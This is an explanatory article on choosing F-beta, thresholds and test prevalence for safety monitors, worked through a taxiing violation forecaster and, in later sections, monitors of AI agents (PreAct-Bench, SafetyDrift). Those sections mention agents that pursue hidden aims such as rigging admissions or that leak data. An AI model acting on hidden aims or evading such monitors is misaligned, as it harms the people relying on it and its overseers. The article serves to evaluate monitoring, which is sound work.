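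Because F-beta can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.50 for F1, 0.20 for F2 and 0.10 for F3. Many classifiers warn by default when the probability passes 0.50, which is too high for any of these scores unless the predictor is perfect. Ye and colleagues note that one earlier method used a threshold of 0.50 for no apparent reason. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) showed that choosing the likelier answer in every case, which maximises accuracy, can leave expected F1 as much as 0.5 below the best achievable.

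The best threshold also depends on the other cases in the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. A classifier that maximises F1 should flag it if every other case in the batch has a lower probability. But in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the classifier should not flag it. This is awkward for a safety monitor, since the danger in one window of taxiing doesn't depend on the other windows in the file.

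The rule assumes calibrated probabilities and a large number of independent cases. A developer can do without calibration if the score puts cases in the same order as their true probabilities, because Ye and colleagues also proved that some threshold on such a score is optimal. The developer can find it by trying thresholds on recorded data. Waegeman and colleagues consider independence realistic for ordinary two-class problems but not for tasks where the answers depend on one another. Consecutive windows from one taxiing run surely depend on one another, since an aircraft drifting in one window is likely to be drifting in the next. The rule is therefore an approximation when there are only a few long runs.

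### The price of a miss

At the best threshold, warning and staying silent are equally good for the score, and this reveals how many false alarms the score treats as equal to one miss. Suppose a miss costs as much as c false alarms and correct decisions cost nothing. For a window with violation probability q, silence costs q × c on average and a warning costs 1 − q. These are equal when c = 1/q − 1. Substituting the threshold F/(1 + β²) for q gives

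price of a miss = (1 + β²) / F<sub>β</sub> − 1.

| F-beta score | Price under F1 | Price under F2 | Price under F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.785 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 15.7 | 32.3 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 49 | 99 |

One miss lowers F3 as much as 9 false alarms when the predictor is perfect, about 12 when it scores 0.785, and about 32 when it scores 0.3. F1 weights the two errors equally only at a score of 1, though people describe it as weighting them equally in general.

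Predictors A and B changed places because raising β raises the number of additional false alarms that cancel out the gain from catching one more violation. Starting from A's scores, that number is 1.9 under F1, 6.9 under F2 and 15.3 under F3. B raises four additional false alarms for each additional violation it catches, so it scores lower than A under F1 and higher under F2 and F3. At β = 1.5 the number is exactly four, so A and B tie.

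Someone looking at the version of F-beta in terms of counts might expect the price to be β² throughout, because misses there have a weight of β² and false alarms a weight of 1. Ferrer shows where this goes wrong by writing the shortfall from a perfect score as

1 − F<sub>β</sub> = (β² × FN + FP) / (β²V + W).

The numerator of 1 − Fβ is a weighted error total that counts each miss as β² and each false alarm as 1. The denominator includes the number of warnings, so if two predictors have the same weighted error total on a test, the one that warns more gets the higher Fβ. For example, in a test with 100 violations, one predictor has 20 misses and 80 false alarms, and another has 10 misses and 170 false alarms. With β = 3, both have a weighted error total of 260, but the first has an F3 of 0.75 and the second 0.78. Ferrer calls this an odd thing to reward, since issuing more warnings is not good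 in itself.

The number of extra false alarms that would cancel the F-beta gain from catching one more violation is (β²V + FP) / TP, where V is the total number of violations. It equals β² if the predictor catches every violation without a false alarm, and it rises with every miss and every false alarm. F-beta therefore penalizes an extra false alarm least, relative to the credit for a caught violation, when the predictor is worst. An operator would want the reverse, because staff who already get twenty false alarms for each real one are unlikely to think the next twenty matter less.

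Under F-beta, a miss also counts for more false alarms as violations become rarer. For the predictor in the previous section, with recall 0.90 and false positive rate 0.02, a miss under F3 is equivalent to 10 false alarms at 50% prevalence, 12 at 1% and 32 at 0.1%. Retuning the threshold at each prevalence would change the figures but not the trend, because the best achievable F-beta falls as violations become rarer. An aircraft that leaves its lane does no more damage at an airport where this seldom happens, so it's hard to see why a miss should count for more there. Lipton and colleagues draw the same contrast with conventional decision rules, in which the threshold depends only on how harmful the two errors are. For a monitor that always warns above a probability of 0.1, like the one for the household robot in the first section, a miss is equivalent to nine false alarms however good the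 monitor is.

### Why beta matters less when violations are rare

As violations become rarer, F-beta favours high-recall predictors less, even if each miss becomes more serious. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) shows that, as prevalence approaches zero, F-beta ranks predictors in the same order as precision, whatever the value of β.

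Their geometry comes down to a simple quotient. At a given prevalence, F-beta puts predictors in the same order as

R / (FPR + ℓ), where ℓ = β²π / (1 − π).

Precision ranks predictors by R / FPR, so F-beta ranks them the same way when ℓ is small compared with their false positive rates. Under F3, ℓ is about 0.09 at 1% prevalence, well above a false positive rate of 0.02, so recall has a strong influence. At 0.1% prevalence, ℓ is about 0.009 and recall has much less influence. This is why the more cautious predictor in the previous section also overtook the original one under F3, but at a lower prevalence than under F1.

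The two findings are compatible because, as violations become rarer, the number of false alarms per violation grows faster than the weight of each false alarm falls relative to a miss. When prevalence drops from 1% to 0.1%, the number of false alarms that F3 counts as equal to one miss rises from 12 to 32, a factor of less than three. The number of false alarms per violation rises about tenfold. A predictor with a high false positive rate therefore loses more from the additional false alarms than it gains from their lower weight.

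A developer could try to compensate for rarer violations by increasing β. Piérard and colleagues discuss a "skew-insensitive" F1 that has this effect. It is the F1 the predictor would have at 50% prevalence, and it ranks predictors as F-beta does when β² equals the number of safe cases per violation. This compensates far too strongly for an operator's purposes. If our predictor's false positive rate dropped from 0.02 to 0.002 at a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would rise from 0.04 to 0.31, but its skew-insensitive F1 would rise only from 0.94 to 0.95.

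*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) adds constants to the F-beta formula to make it less sensitive to class imbalance. The resulting robust score includes F-beta as a special case, but the user has to choose several constants instead of only beta.

### Warning on everything

The threshold rule has an odd consequence for a predictor that has learned nothing and gives every window the prevalence as its probability. Lipton and colleagues proved that warning on every window maximises this predictor's expected F1, however rare violations are.

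Suppose 10 windows in 1,000 lead to a violation. Warning in 10 windows chosen at random catches 0.1 violations on average and has an expected F1 of about 0.010. The expected F1 rises to about 0.018 with 100 random warnings and 0.020 with warnings in all 1,000 windows. An extra warning raises expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Each random warning has a 1% chance of being right, which is always enough because half the F1 stays just below 1% even when the predictor always warns. The same holds for any positive β, where the threshold is F-beta divided by (1 + β²). If π is the share of windows that lead to a violation, this threshold peaks at π / (1 + β²π) when the predictor always warns, which is still below π.

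If a miss always counted as nine false alarms, staying silent throughout would be better than warning throughout, because its 10 misses would equal 90 false alarms, compared with 990 from constant warning. F1 is higher for constant warning because, at a score of 0.020, it weights a miss as heavily as 100 false alarms, and there are only 99 safe windows per violation.

A developer with one safety rule and one score would see the 0.020 and discard the predictor. The danger is greater in systems with many categories. Lipton and colleagues studied programs that tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If such a program has lost the information to recognise a rare term, and its developers choose the threshold that maximises that term's F1, the program will frequently attach the term to articles. A monitor with a separate threshold for each of many safety rules could fail in the same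 way, raising constant alarms for the rules it predicts worst.

### The reasons authors give for their beta

Most authors set β to 1 when they use F-beta on imbalanced data, according to a 2016 survey by Branco and colleagues that Christen and colleagues quote. Christen and colleagues also found that many publications give no reason for using the F-measure, or say only that it is common in their field. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) says that β can be chosen arbitrarily but is conventionally 0.5, 1 or 2.

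Authors who set β above 1 usually explain that misses are worse than false alarms. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, recommends a higher β if the developer wants to penalise misses more heavily, but this recommendation doesn't specify how much higher.

The closest case to safety monitoring is *Balanced Semi-Supervised Generative Adversarial Network for Damage Assessment from Low-Data Imbalanced-Class Regime* (2022), which is about recognising structural damage. It calls β = 2 a common value but argues that engineers need a higher one because they have so little tolerance for missed damage. It uses F2 and F5 and also considers other values from 1 to 10. The argument would support β = 3 just as well as β = 5. Under F5, a miss counts at least as much as 25 false alarms, and the paper justifies this by the low tolerance without estimating the cost of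 a missed crack or an unnecessary inspection. Given this uncertainty, showing a range of values is sensible because readers who judge the costs differently can look up a different β.

Berry (2021), in lecture slides on AI tools for requirements engineering (working out what a piece of software must do), gives a rule that ties β more closely to the effort of finding a correct answer. The rule sets β to one divided by the fraction of items that are correct answers. If one item in 100 is correct, a person has to examine 100 items on average to find one, so β is 100. *Which AI Technique Is Better to Classify Requirements?* (2023) applies the rule to classifying software requirements, with a separate β for each class.

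The reasoning makes sense when a person would otherwise have to read everything, but the formula sets β too high because F-beta squares it. If missing an item is as bad as examining 100 others, β² should be around 100 and β around 10. With β = 100, a miss lowers the score at least as much as 10,000 false alarms, and a program that flags every item scores 0.99 at 1% prevalence. Such a score would be useless for a monitor that interrupts a pilot.

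*Visual-Based Analysis of Classification Measures with Applications to Imbalanced Data* (2017) also takes β from the class ratio, using 5 when one case in six is positive. Its formula appears to leave β unsquared, in which case its 5 is equivalent to √5, or about 2.2, in the usual notation. β values from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

### Choosing beta from the data

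Piérard and colleagues propose a method for choosing β that doesn't require judging how bad each type of error is. They rank a set of predictors by precision and again by recall. As β grows from zero, the F-beta ranking changes from the precision ranking to the recall ranking, one swap of neighbours at a time. They define the best β as the value at which half the swaps have happened.

For every pair of predictors that precision and recall rank in opposite orders, there is a value of β² at which their F-beta scores tie. The median of these values gives the β² to use. Predictors A and B tie at β² = 2.25, and since they are the only predictors in the set, this is also the median, so β = 1.5.

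The method was tested on 53 videos, each with results from about 60 programs that separate moving objects from the background. The best β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79, and it was between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of the videos. When precision and recall disagreed about which of two programs was better, F1 ordered them the same way as the halfway ranking about 78% of the time on average. A simple shortcut, which sets β² to the total false alarms from all the programs divided by their total misses, matched the halfway ranking about 90% of the time.

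In a medical imaging contest with 16 entries, the halfway value was 0.43, and any β above about 1.51 gave the same ranking as recall alone. An organiser who chose F2 there as a moderate compromise would unknowingly have ranked the entries by recall alone. The method is useful for checking for this problem, and the check requires only the published counts.

Setting β at the halfway point between two rankings of the predictors has a basic weakness for a safety monitor. The halfway point depends on which predictors are in the set, so β can change when another team submits an entry, even though a miss does as much harm as before. An operator may also have good reasons to want a β that is closer to one ranking than the other.

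A developer who knows that one miss is as bad as c false alarms can set β to match, using β² = (c × TP − FP) / V, where V is the number of violations. In the example with 1,000 windows, suppose c is 20. The developer should then warn at any probability above 1/21, or about 0.048, which produces 230 warnings, 40 of them right. This gives β² = (20 × 40 − 190) / 50 = 12.2, so β is about 3.5. If a later version of the predictor made no mistakes, the same c would require β = √20, or about 4.5. Since β has to change whenever the predictor does, it would be simpler to keep the threshold of 0.048 and score the predictor by its false alarms plus 20 times its misses.

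## How do the scores work out for a real violation forecaster?

Sharifi and colleagues published the numbers of misses and false alarms, as well as the scores, for the taxiing monitor described in the first section. They tested it on two safety rules in the same simulated runs: the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 5 degrees of the centreline's direction. Their best forecaster reached an F3 of 0.994 on the centreline rule and 0.785 on the heading rule, but its margin over a program that always warns was much larger on the heading rule.

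### A quantile as the threshold

Each forecaster predicts a probability distribution for the safety metric at each of the next three seconds. The developer chooses a quantile of that distribution. The 0.975 quantile, for example, is the value that the metric has a 97.5% chance of staying below, according to the forecaster. The monitor warns if the chosen quantile reaches zero in any of the three seconds.

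Suppose the aircraft's heading is 3 degrees off, so the heading metric is −2. The forecaster's medians (0.5 quantiles) for the next three seconds are −1.8, −1.5 and −1.1, and its 0.975 quantiles are −0.9, −0.1 and +0.6. A monitor set to the median gives no warning, but one set to 0.975 does, because the forecast puts the chance that the aircraft will be over the limit in the third second at more than 2.5%.

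Choosing a quantile q therefore means warning whenever any one second has a violation probability of at least 1 − q. The study's four main quantiles, 0.5, 0.95, 0.975 and 0.995, correspond to thresholds of 50%, 5%, 2.5% and 0.5%. These are probabilities for a single second, and the probability of a violation somewhere in the three-second window is at least as high and could be up to three times as high.

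Sharifi and colleagues compared four neural forecasters. Seq2Seq, MQCNN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) forecast all three seconds at once. DeepAR forecasts one second at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next, so its errors can accumulate. It also can't use the steering network's estimates, and relies on the past values of the safety metric and the fixed conditions of the run.

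The data came from 1,996 runs in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, lasting about 200 seconds on average. The team used the first 80% of each run for training, including a portion for tuning, and the last 20% for testing. They trained each forecaster 30 times and reported averages, so the published counts are not whole numbers.

### Three scores, three quantiles

These are the TFT's results for the heading rule. The study does not report F1 or F2, so they are calculated here from its average precision and recall. The highest value of each score is in bold.

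| Quantile | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 867 | 420 | 326 | 154 |
| False alarms | 345 | 1,753 | 2,386 | 4,809 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.515 | 0.451 | 0.308 |
| Recall | 0.618 | 0.815 | 0.857 | 0.932 |
| F1 | **0.699** | 0.631 | 0.591 | 0.463 |
| F2 | 0.648 | **0.730** | 0.726 | 0.663 |
| F3 | 0.633 | 0.770 | **0.785** | 0.774 |

A developer who maximised F1 would choose the median, one who maximised F2 would choose the 0.95 quantile, and one who maximised F3 would choose the 0.975 quantile. The F2 scores at 0.95 and 0.975 are nearly tied, so 0.975 could easily have scored higher. Moving from the median to the 0.975 quantile avoids 541 misses and adds 2,041 false alarms, or nearly four false alarms per miss avoided.

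The reason for the three different choices is easier to see if we look only at the warnings that each higher quantile adds.

| Change of quantile | Misses avoided | False alarms added | Share of added warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 447 | 1,408 | 24% |
| 0.95 to 0.975 | 94 | 633 | 13% |
| 0.975 to 0.995 | 172 | 2,423 | 6.6% |

By the threshold rule in the previous section, added warnings raise F-beta only if the share that are correct exceeds the current score divided by (1 + β²). At the median, that minimum is 35% for F1 and 13% for F2. In the first batch of added warnings, 24% are correct, so F1 falls and F2 rises. In the next batch, 13% are correct, which is just below the new minimum of 14.6% for F2 but well above the 7.7% for F3. In the last batch, 6.6% are correct, which is below even the F3 minimum, now 7.9%.

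Sharifi and colleagues chose β = 3 because a missed violation can have severe consequences, while a false alarm causes inconvenience or delay. In this system, a false alarm could disengage autonomous taxiing or bring the aircraft to an emergency stop. They don't estimate how much harm either error causes, so their results can't show that catching one more violation justifies four extra stops.

There could be many stops. The test portions add up to roughly 22 hours of taxiing, so 2,386 false alarms is about one every 33 seconds, compared with one every four minutes at the median. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a crew would experience several of these as a single alarm, but even a fraction of that rate would be hard to tolerate.

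One electronic copy of the paper misprints the denominator of the F3 formula as 9 × precision × recall, which would give every predictor a score of 10/9. Sharifi's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, includes the same study and gives the denominator as 9 × precision + recall. The reported scores fit this version. At the 0.975 quantile, for example, it gives 0.786 from the average precision and recall, close to the reported average of 0.785.

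### How common are violations of each rule?

The study doesn't report how many test windows contained a violation, but the number can be inferred. Misses are the share of violations that recall leaves out, so

number of violations = misses / (1 − recall).

The number of actual violations, counted in windows, equals the number of misses divided by one minus recall. For the heading rule, the TFT's results at the median give 866.9 / (1 − 0.618) ≈ 2,270, and its other quantiles give nearly the same number. For the centreline rule, the TFT's recall is so close to 1 that rounding would distort the answer, but Seq2Seq's 2,062.9 misses at a recall of 0.958 give 2,062.9 / (1 − 0.958) ≈ 49,000. The same runs therefore contain over 20 times as many centreline violations as heading violations.

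The violations also differ in length. About 52% of the runs (roughly 1,038) had a centreline violation in the test portion, and 21.9% (roughly 437) had a heading violation. The affected runs averaged about 47 violating windows for the centreline and five for heading. Because the windows overlap, a single three-second heading error would be enough to produce five.

Sharifi and colleagues attribute the large number of centreline violations to the many runs in which the steering network detected a false centreline more than 5 metres to the side of the real one, and the aircraft kept taxiing along it. The forecaster receives the aircraft's recent true distance from the centreline. If the aircraft has been 6 metres off for the past nine seconds, it's not hard to predict that it will still be over the limit in the next three. This is closer to detecting a violation than to predicting one, and the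 published scores don't separate these windows from those in which the aircraft was about to cross the limit for the first time.

### The two rules against the always-warn baseline

The always-warn score depends on prevalence, and so on the total number of windows, which the study doesn't give either. But the total must be at least the number of violations plus the most false alarms any forecaster raised. DeepAR raised the most, with 19,859 for the centreline rule at the 0.995 quantile, so there were at least 49,000 + 19,859 ≈ 68,900 windows. Both rules apply to the same runs, so the same minimum should hold for the heading rule.

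Prevalence is therefore at most 49,000 / 68,900 ≈ 71% for the centreline and 2,270 / 68,900 ≈ 3.3% for heading. The always-warn formula then gives an F3 of at most 0.96 for the centreline and 0.25 for heading.

The centreline baseline is probably not far below its maximum. The paper describes the centreline data as balanced, and at a prevalence of 50% a forecaster that always warns would score 0.91. A more exact figure is hard to get from the published numbers. Runs of 200 seconds would have test portions of only 40 seconds, too short for 47 violating windows, so the affected runs must have been longer than average or the study must have counted windows in a way it doesn't explain.

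Here are the TFT's results for both rules at the 0.975 quantile.

| | Centreline | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Violating windows (inferred) | about 49,000 | about 2,270 |
| Misses | 78 | 326 |
| False alarms | 2,190 | 2,386 |
| Precision | 0.957 | 0.451 |
| Recall | 0.998 | 0.857 |
| F3 | 0.994 | 0.785 |
| Always-warn F3 (inferred) | 0.96 at most | 0.25 at most |

The centreline and heading warnings include almost the same number of false alarms, but precision is more than twice as high for the centreline because its warnings include about 49,000 true positives, compared with about 1,900 for heading. At the median, the false alarm counts are even closer, with 348 for the centreline and 345 for heading, and precision is 0.993 for the centreline and 0.804 for heading.

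The heading score of 0.785 is at least 0.53 higher than the score for always warning. On the centreline, a perfect forecaster would score only 0.04 to 0.09 higher than always warning. All 16 combinations of forecaster and quantile that the study tabulates for the centreline have an F3 between 0.952 and 0.994, and several may be no better than always warning.

Rarity explains only part of the lower heading score. If half of all windows had contained a heading violation, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would have been about 0.96 and F3 about 0.87. That increase in F3 covers less than half of the gap between 0.785 and 0.994. The rest of the gap comes mainly from lower recall, which doesn't depend on prevalence. Heading violations were harder to predict, perhaps because they were so brief.

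Because there is so little room above the baseline, small differences in F3 can accompany large differences in behaviour. At the 0.995 quantile, DeepAR missed about 10 centreline violations and raised 19,859 false alarms, for an F3 of 0.961. Seq2Seq missed 1,670 and raised 1,643 false alarms, for an F3 of 0.966. Sharifi and colleagues warn that models whose F3 scores differ by only 1–2% can differ a hundredfold in misses.

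A forecaster can also be good at predicting the metric and still give poor warnings. The study measures forecast error with quantile loss. If the true value is y and the forecast of quantile q is ŷ, the loss is

q × (y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low, and (1 − q) × (ŷ − y) when it is too high.

At q = 0.995, a forecast that is a metre too low adds 199 times as much to the loss as one that is a metre too high. A forecaster can therefore keep its loss small by setting its upper values high, which leads to false alarms. DeepAR's normalized loss at this quantile was about a seventh of Seq2Seq's (0.003 against 0.020), even though it raised 12 times as many false alarms. Sharifi and colleagues found that forecast error gave some indication of recall, but not of precision or F3, and advise developers to calculate those before choosing a model.

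### The driving case

The study also applied the method to a simulated car that must stay within 5 metres of the centre of its track. This dataset is much smaller, with 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. In 33.7% of them, the test portion contains a violation. The TFT again had the highest F3 of the four forecasters at each of these quantiles, though its lead over Seq2Seq at the median was not statistically significant. F1 and F2 are calculated as before.

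| Quantile | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 55.6 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| False alarms | 12.9 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 97.1 |
| Precision | 0.880 | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.605 |
| Recall | 0.627 | 0.918 | 0.949 | 0.985 |
| F1 | 0.732 | **0.803** | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| F2 | 0.665 | 0.868 | **0.879** | 0.875 |
| F3 | 0.645 | 0.892 | 0.912 | **0.927** |

The best quantile again depends on β, but for each β it is one step higher than with the heading rule. F1 is highest at 0.95, F2 at 0.975 and F3 at 0.995. A developer therefore can't assume that the best quantile for one system will also be best for another, even if both use the same forecaster and the same β. The study tested no quantile above 0.995, so a higher one might have given a better F3.

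The misses and recall imply about 149 violating windows. MQCNN raised 181 false alarms at the 0.995 quantile, so there were at least 330 windows in total, and a program that always warns would score at most 0.89. The TFT beats that with 0.927, but MQCNN's 0.880 and Seq2Seq's 0.866 at the same quantile might not.

### From the simulator to ordinary taxiing

The precision figures don't describe ordinary operation. Sharifi and colleagues spread their taxiing runs evenly over different times of day, levels of cloud cover, and starting positions and headings, so that the runs would include many different violations. This is a sensible way to train a forecaster, but it makes violations much more common than at a working airport, where far fewer than half of taxiing aircraft leave their lane. With fewer violations, and the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be lower.

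The team couldn't get access to TaxiNet, Boeing's steering network for this task, so it used a smaller open-source version called TinyTaxiNet. A better network would probably cause fewer violations, and perhaps different ones. The weather stayed constant within each run, and the test portions came from the end of the same runs that supplied the training data, so the results don't show how well the forecasters would do on entirely new runs.

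The scores also apply to a three-second forecast. In further tests with a 12-second forecast, DeepAR scored higher than the TFT, but the best F3 was lower than the TFT's at three seconds. Longer windows are more likely to contain a violation, so the always-warn score rises with forecast length. The team left horizons beyond 12 seconds out of the main comparison because the mix of violating and safe windows became too uneven.

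An average can also hide conditions in which the score is lower. Sharifi and colleagues found that the TFT's centreline F3 at the 0.995 quantile was lowest on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud, at 0.952, compared with 0.973 on clearer afternoons. The forecasts may have been worse under cloud, or violations may have been rarer, which would lower F3 by itself. Recall and the false positive rate for each condition would distinguish the two explanations.

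In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) later used the TFT design as one of 14 baselines for predicting unsafe behaviour. Its F1 was 0.608 for drones and 0.432 for a walking robot. The researchers trained it afresh on their own data, so these results don't show how the taxiing monitor would perform outside its simulator.

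## Does a test score still hold where violations are rarer?

Violations usually make up a far larger share of a test than of everyday operation. A reader who knows the test's prevalence can correct precision and F-beta for the difference with a few lines of arithmetic, if the cases in use are about as hard as those in the test. The corrected precision is often less than half the precision measured on the test.

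### Why tests contain so many violations

If one case in 1,000 is a violation, a test needs 100,000 cases to include 100 violations, and somebody has to label every case. Developers therefore collect or create violations for the test.

Some benchmarks use paired runs. For *PreAct-Bench*, a language model wrote two runs for each task, one harmless and one serving a hidden aim such as rigging PhD admissions. Pairing stops a monitor from scoring well just by recognising suspicious kinds of task, but it also fixes the prevalence of violations at 50%.

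Some test sets contain equal numbers of each class. *VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to sort dashcam clips into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. Collisions make up about 1,000 of its 53,000 clips, or 1.9%, but a third of its test set, which has 66 clips of each kind. Even 1.9% is higher than the rate in ordinary driving, because nearly all the source videos contain a collision or a near-collision.

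Developers also choose hard cases, since they learn little from easy ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and states that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. Ayotunde and colleagues, whose drone data appeared at the end of the previous section, used software that keeps moving and resizing obstacles until a simulated drone has trouble finding a safe path.

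Prevalence can also shift by accident. Ayotunde and colleagues put the earliest 80% of their drone windows into the training set, the next 10% into the validation set (used for tuning) and the last 10% into the test set. Splitting by time is common for time series because it keeps a model from training on data recorded after the windows it is tested on. But unlike a stratified random split, it doesn't keep the share of unsafe windows the same in each set. There were 76 safe windows per unsafe one in training, 8 in validation and 13 in the test set. By those ratios, the last fifth of the windows contains nearly two thirds of the unsafe ones.

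### The conversion

To estimate a predictor's scores at another prevalence:

1. Find its recall and false positive rate on the test. If a paper gives only precision P, recall R and prevalence π, the false positive rate is R × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π).
2. Choose the prevalence expected in use.
3. Put that prevalence into the precision formula from the second section, leaving recall and the false positive rate as they were.
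4. Calculate F-beta from the new precision and the old recall.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their *SafetyDrift* monitor, which predicts data leaks and similar violations by AI agents, on 38 runs that ended in a violation and 34 that didn't. It caught 36 of the 38, a recall of 94.7%, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34, a false positive rate of 11.8%. So 36 of its 40 warnings were correct, a precision of 90%.

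Now suppose 4% of runs end in a violation. Out of 1,000 runs, 40 end in a violation and 960 are safe. The monitor catches about 38 of the violations and flags about 113 of the safe runs, so its precision is 38 / 151, or 0.25.

| Share of runs with a violation | 53% (the test) | 4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| F3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| F3, always-warn | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

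The monitor's F3 of 0.94 on the test is only 0.02 above the score for always warning. At 4% prevalence, the monitor scores far above always warning, but three in four of its warnings are false.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a shorter route that starts from the counts. They multiply the false alarms by a weight w and recalculate:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP),

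where w is the number of safe cases per violation in use divided by the number in the test. For *SafetyDrift* at 4% prevalence, w is 24 / 0.895, or 26.8, and the result is 36 / (36 + 26.8 × 4) = 0.25 again. "Calibrated" here means adjusted to a reference prevalence, and has nothing to do with the calibrated probabilities of the third section. Dividing the formula by TP shows that converting precision doesn't even require the recall:

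calibrated precision = 1 / (1 + w × (1 − P)/P).

The older way to do this is to discard test cases at random until the classes have the desired ratio, score the rest, and average over many repeats. Siblini and colleagues compared this method with the formula on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The average over 1,000 repeats was very close to the formula's result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the behaviour of language models, uses an F1 adjusted in the same way and shows mathematically that the test's class ratio cancels out.

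The user has to choose the reference prevalence carefully. The "skew-insensitive" F1 in the third section is F1 calibrated to a reference prevalence of 50%. On four datasets with under 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that scores calibrated to 50% ranked models quite differently from the original scores. They advise developers preparing for deployment to use the lowest prevalence likely to occur, which gives the worst case for precision.

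### A monitor that may only recognise the task

The 4% in the example is close to a real figure. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran their agents on four types of task, and violations were common in two of them.

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 | 3% |

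A rule that ignores the agent's actions and warns on every communication and data-handling run, but never on the other two types, would perform about as well as the monitor. Over all 357 runs, it would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). On the 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The test sample kept the task types and outcomes in proportion, and on such a sample the rule would catch 36 of 38 violations and flag 4 of 34 safe runs, the same counts as the monitor.

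This could be a coincidence, but the monitor's design makes it likely that the two behave alike. For administration and debugging, its estimated probability of a violation within five steps stays below 5% whatever the agent has done. For data handling, it is at least 56% from the start. The paper reports good results with thresholds of 40% to 50%, at which the monitor would never warn on the first two task types and would always warn on data handling. But each task type can have its own threshold, and the paper doesn't list them. The monitor may also time its warnings better than a rule that warns at the first step.

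If the monitor works this way, the converted precision of 0.25 applies to hardly anyone. A company that uses agents only for system administration has a prevalence of about 4%, but the monitor would never warn there, so it would miss every violation. Another company might use agents only for data handling and have violations in only 4% of runs. The monitor would warn on every run there, so its precision would be 0.04. The 0.25 holds only if the violating runs and the safe runs each contain the same mix of tasks as in the test.

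Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude only that a single monitor for all task types would flag too many administration tasks or miss violations in communication tasks. Their results are also a reason to report recall and false positive rate separately for each type, although two types have too few violations for a useful estimate of recall.

The prevalence of violations in the test may be too high because the labels depend on which tools the agent used and which files it read. An agent that removed the confidential details before sending its email still counts as a violator.

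### PreAct-Bench at 8%

*PreAct-Bench* cuts off each bad run before the first openly unethical step. Its main score, Prefix Foresight F1, is a model's F1 after it has seen a given share of the steps that remain. The results here are for models that saw all of those steps. Most models do far worse when they see only the first 40%. On the academic runs, the score of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, falls from 0.891 to 0.249.

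Like the small Qwen model in the second section, Gemma3-4B averages an F1 of 0.667, which is what a predictor that always warns would score on this balanced test. Its F1 in every subject area is within 0.003 of that value. At a prevalence of 8%, always warning would score 0.15.

*PreAct-Bench* also reports precision converted to a violation rate of 8%, using the formula above. The F1 scores in the last column are calculated here from that precision and the published miss rates.

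| Model | F1 at 50% | Recall | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.861 | 0.349 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.445 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.627 | 0.555 | 0.828 | 0.66 |

On the balanced test, Gemma3-27B scores slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Gemma's false positive rate works out at about 14%, which has little effect on its score when only half the runs are harmless. If only 8% of runs contained violations, about two thirds of its warnings would be false and its F1 would be far lower.

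The paper concludes from the balanced scores that models monitor worse when they write out their reasoning first. For Qwen3-8B, that depends on the prevalence of bad runs. With reasoning, the model misses more bad runs but raises far fewer false alarms, so reasoning lowers its F1 at 50% prevalence but raises it at 8%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning lowers F1 at both. The published miss rates don't exactly match the balanced F1 scores, perhaps because they come from separate runs, so the last column is approximate.

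GPT-5.4 had a precision of 1.000 because it flagged none of the harmless runs, but it missed 31% of the bad ones. A test with a few hundred harmless runs can't show that it never flags one. If it flagged one in 500 harmless runs, its precision would be 0.97 if 8% of runs were bad, but 0.26 if 0.1% were.

The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad runs and its precision is at least 70% when 8% of runs are bad. None of the seven models in its main comparison met both conditions. The 8% is the share of people's chatbot queries that are malicious, which the paper describes as only the closest available proxy for how often the models themselves misbehave. If agents misbehave in 1% of runs, Gemma3-27B's precision falls to about 6%.

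### Rebalancing the training data or the test

When violations are rare, a model can learn to predict "safe" nearly every time. Developers often respond by raising the share of violations in the training data. This is a design choice, like the choice of a neural network, and developers can check whether it worked by using an unchanged test. But raising the share of violations in the test changes the score even when the predictor stays the same.

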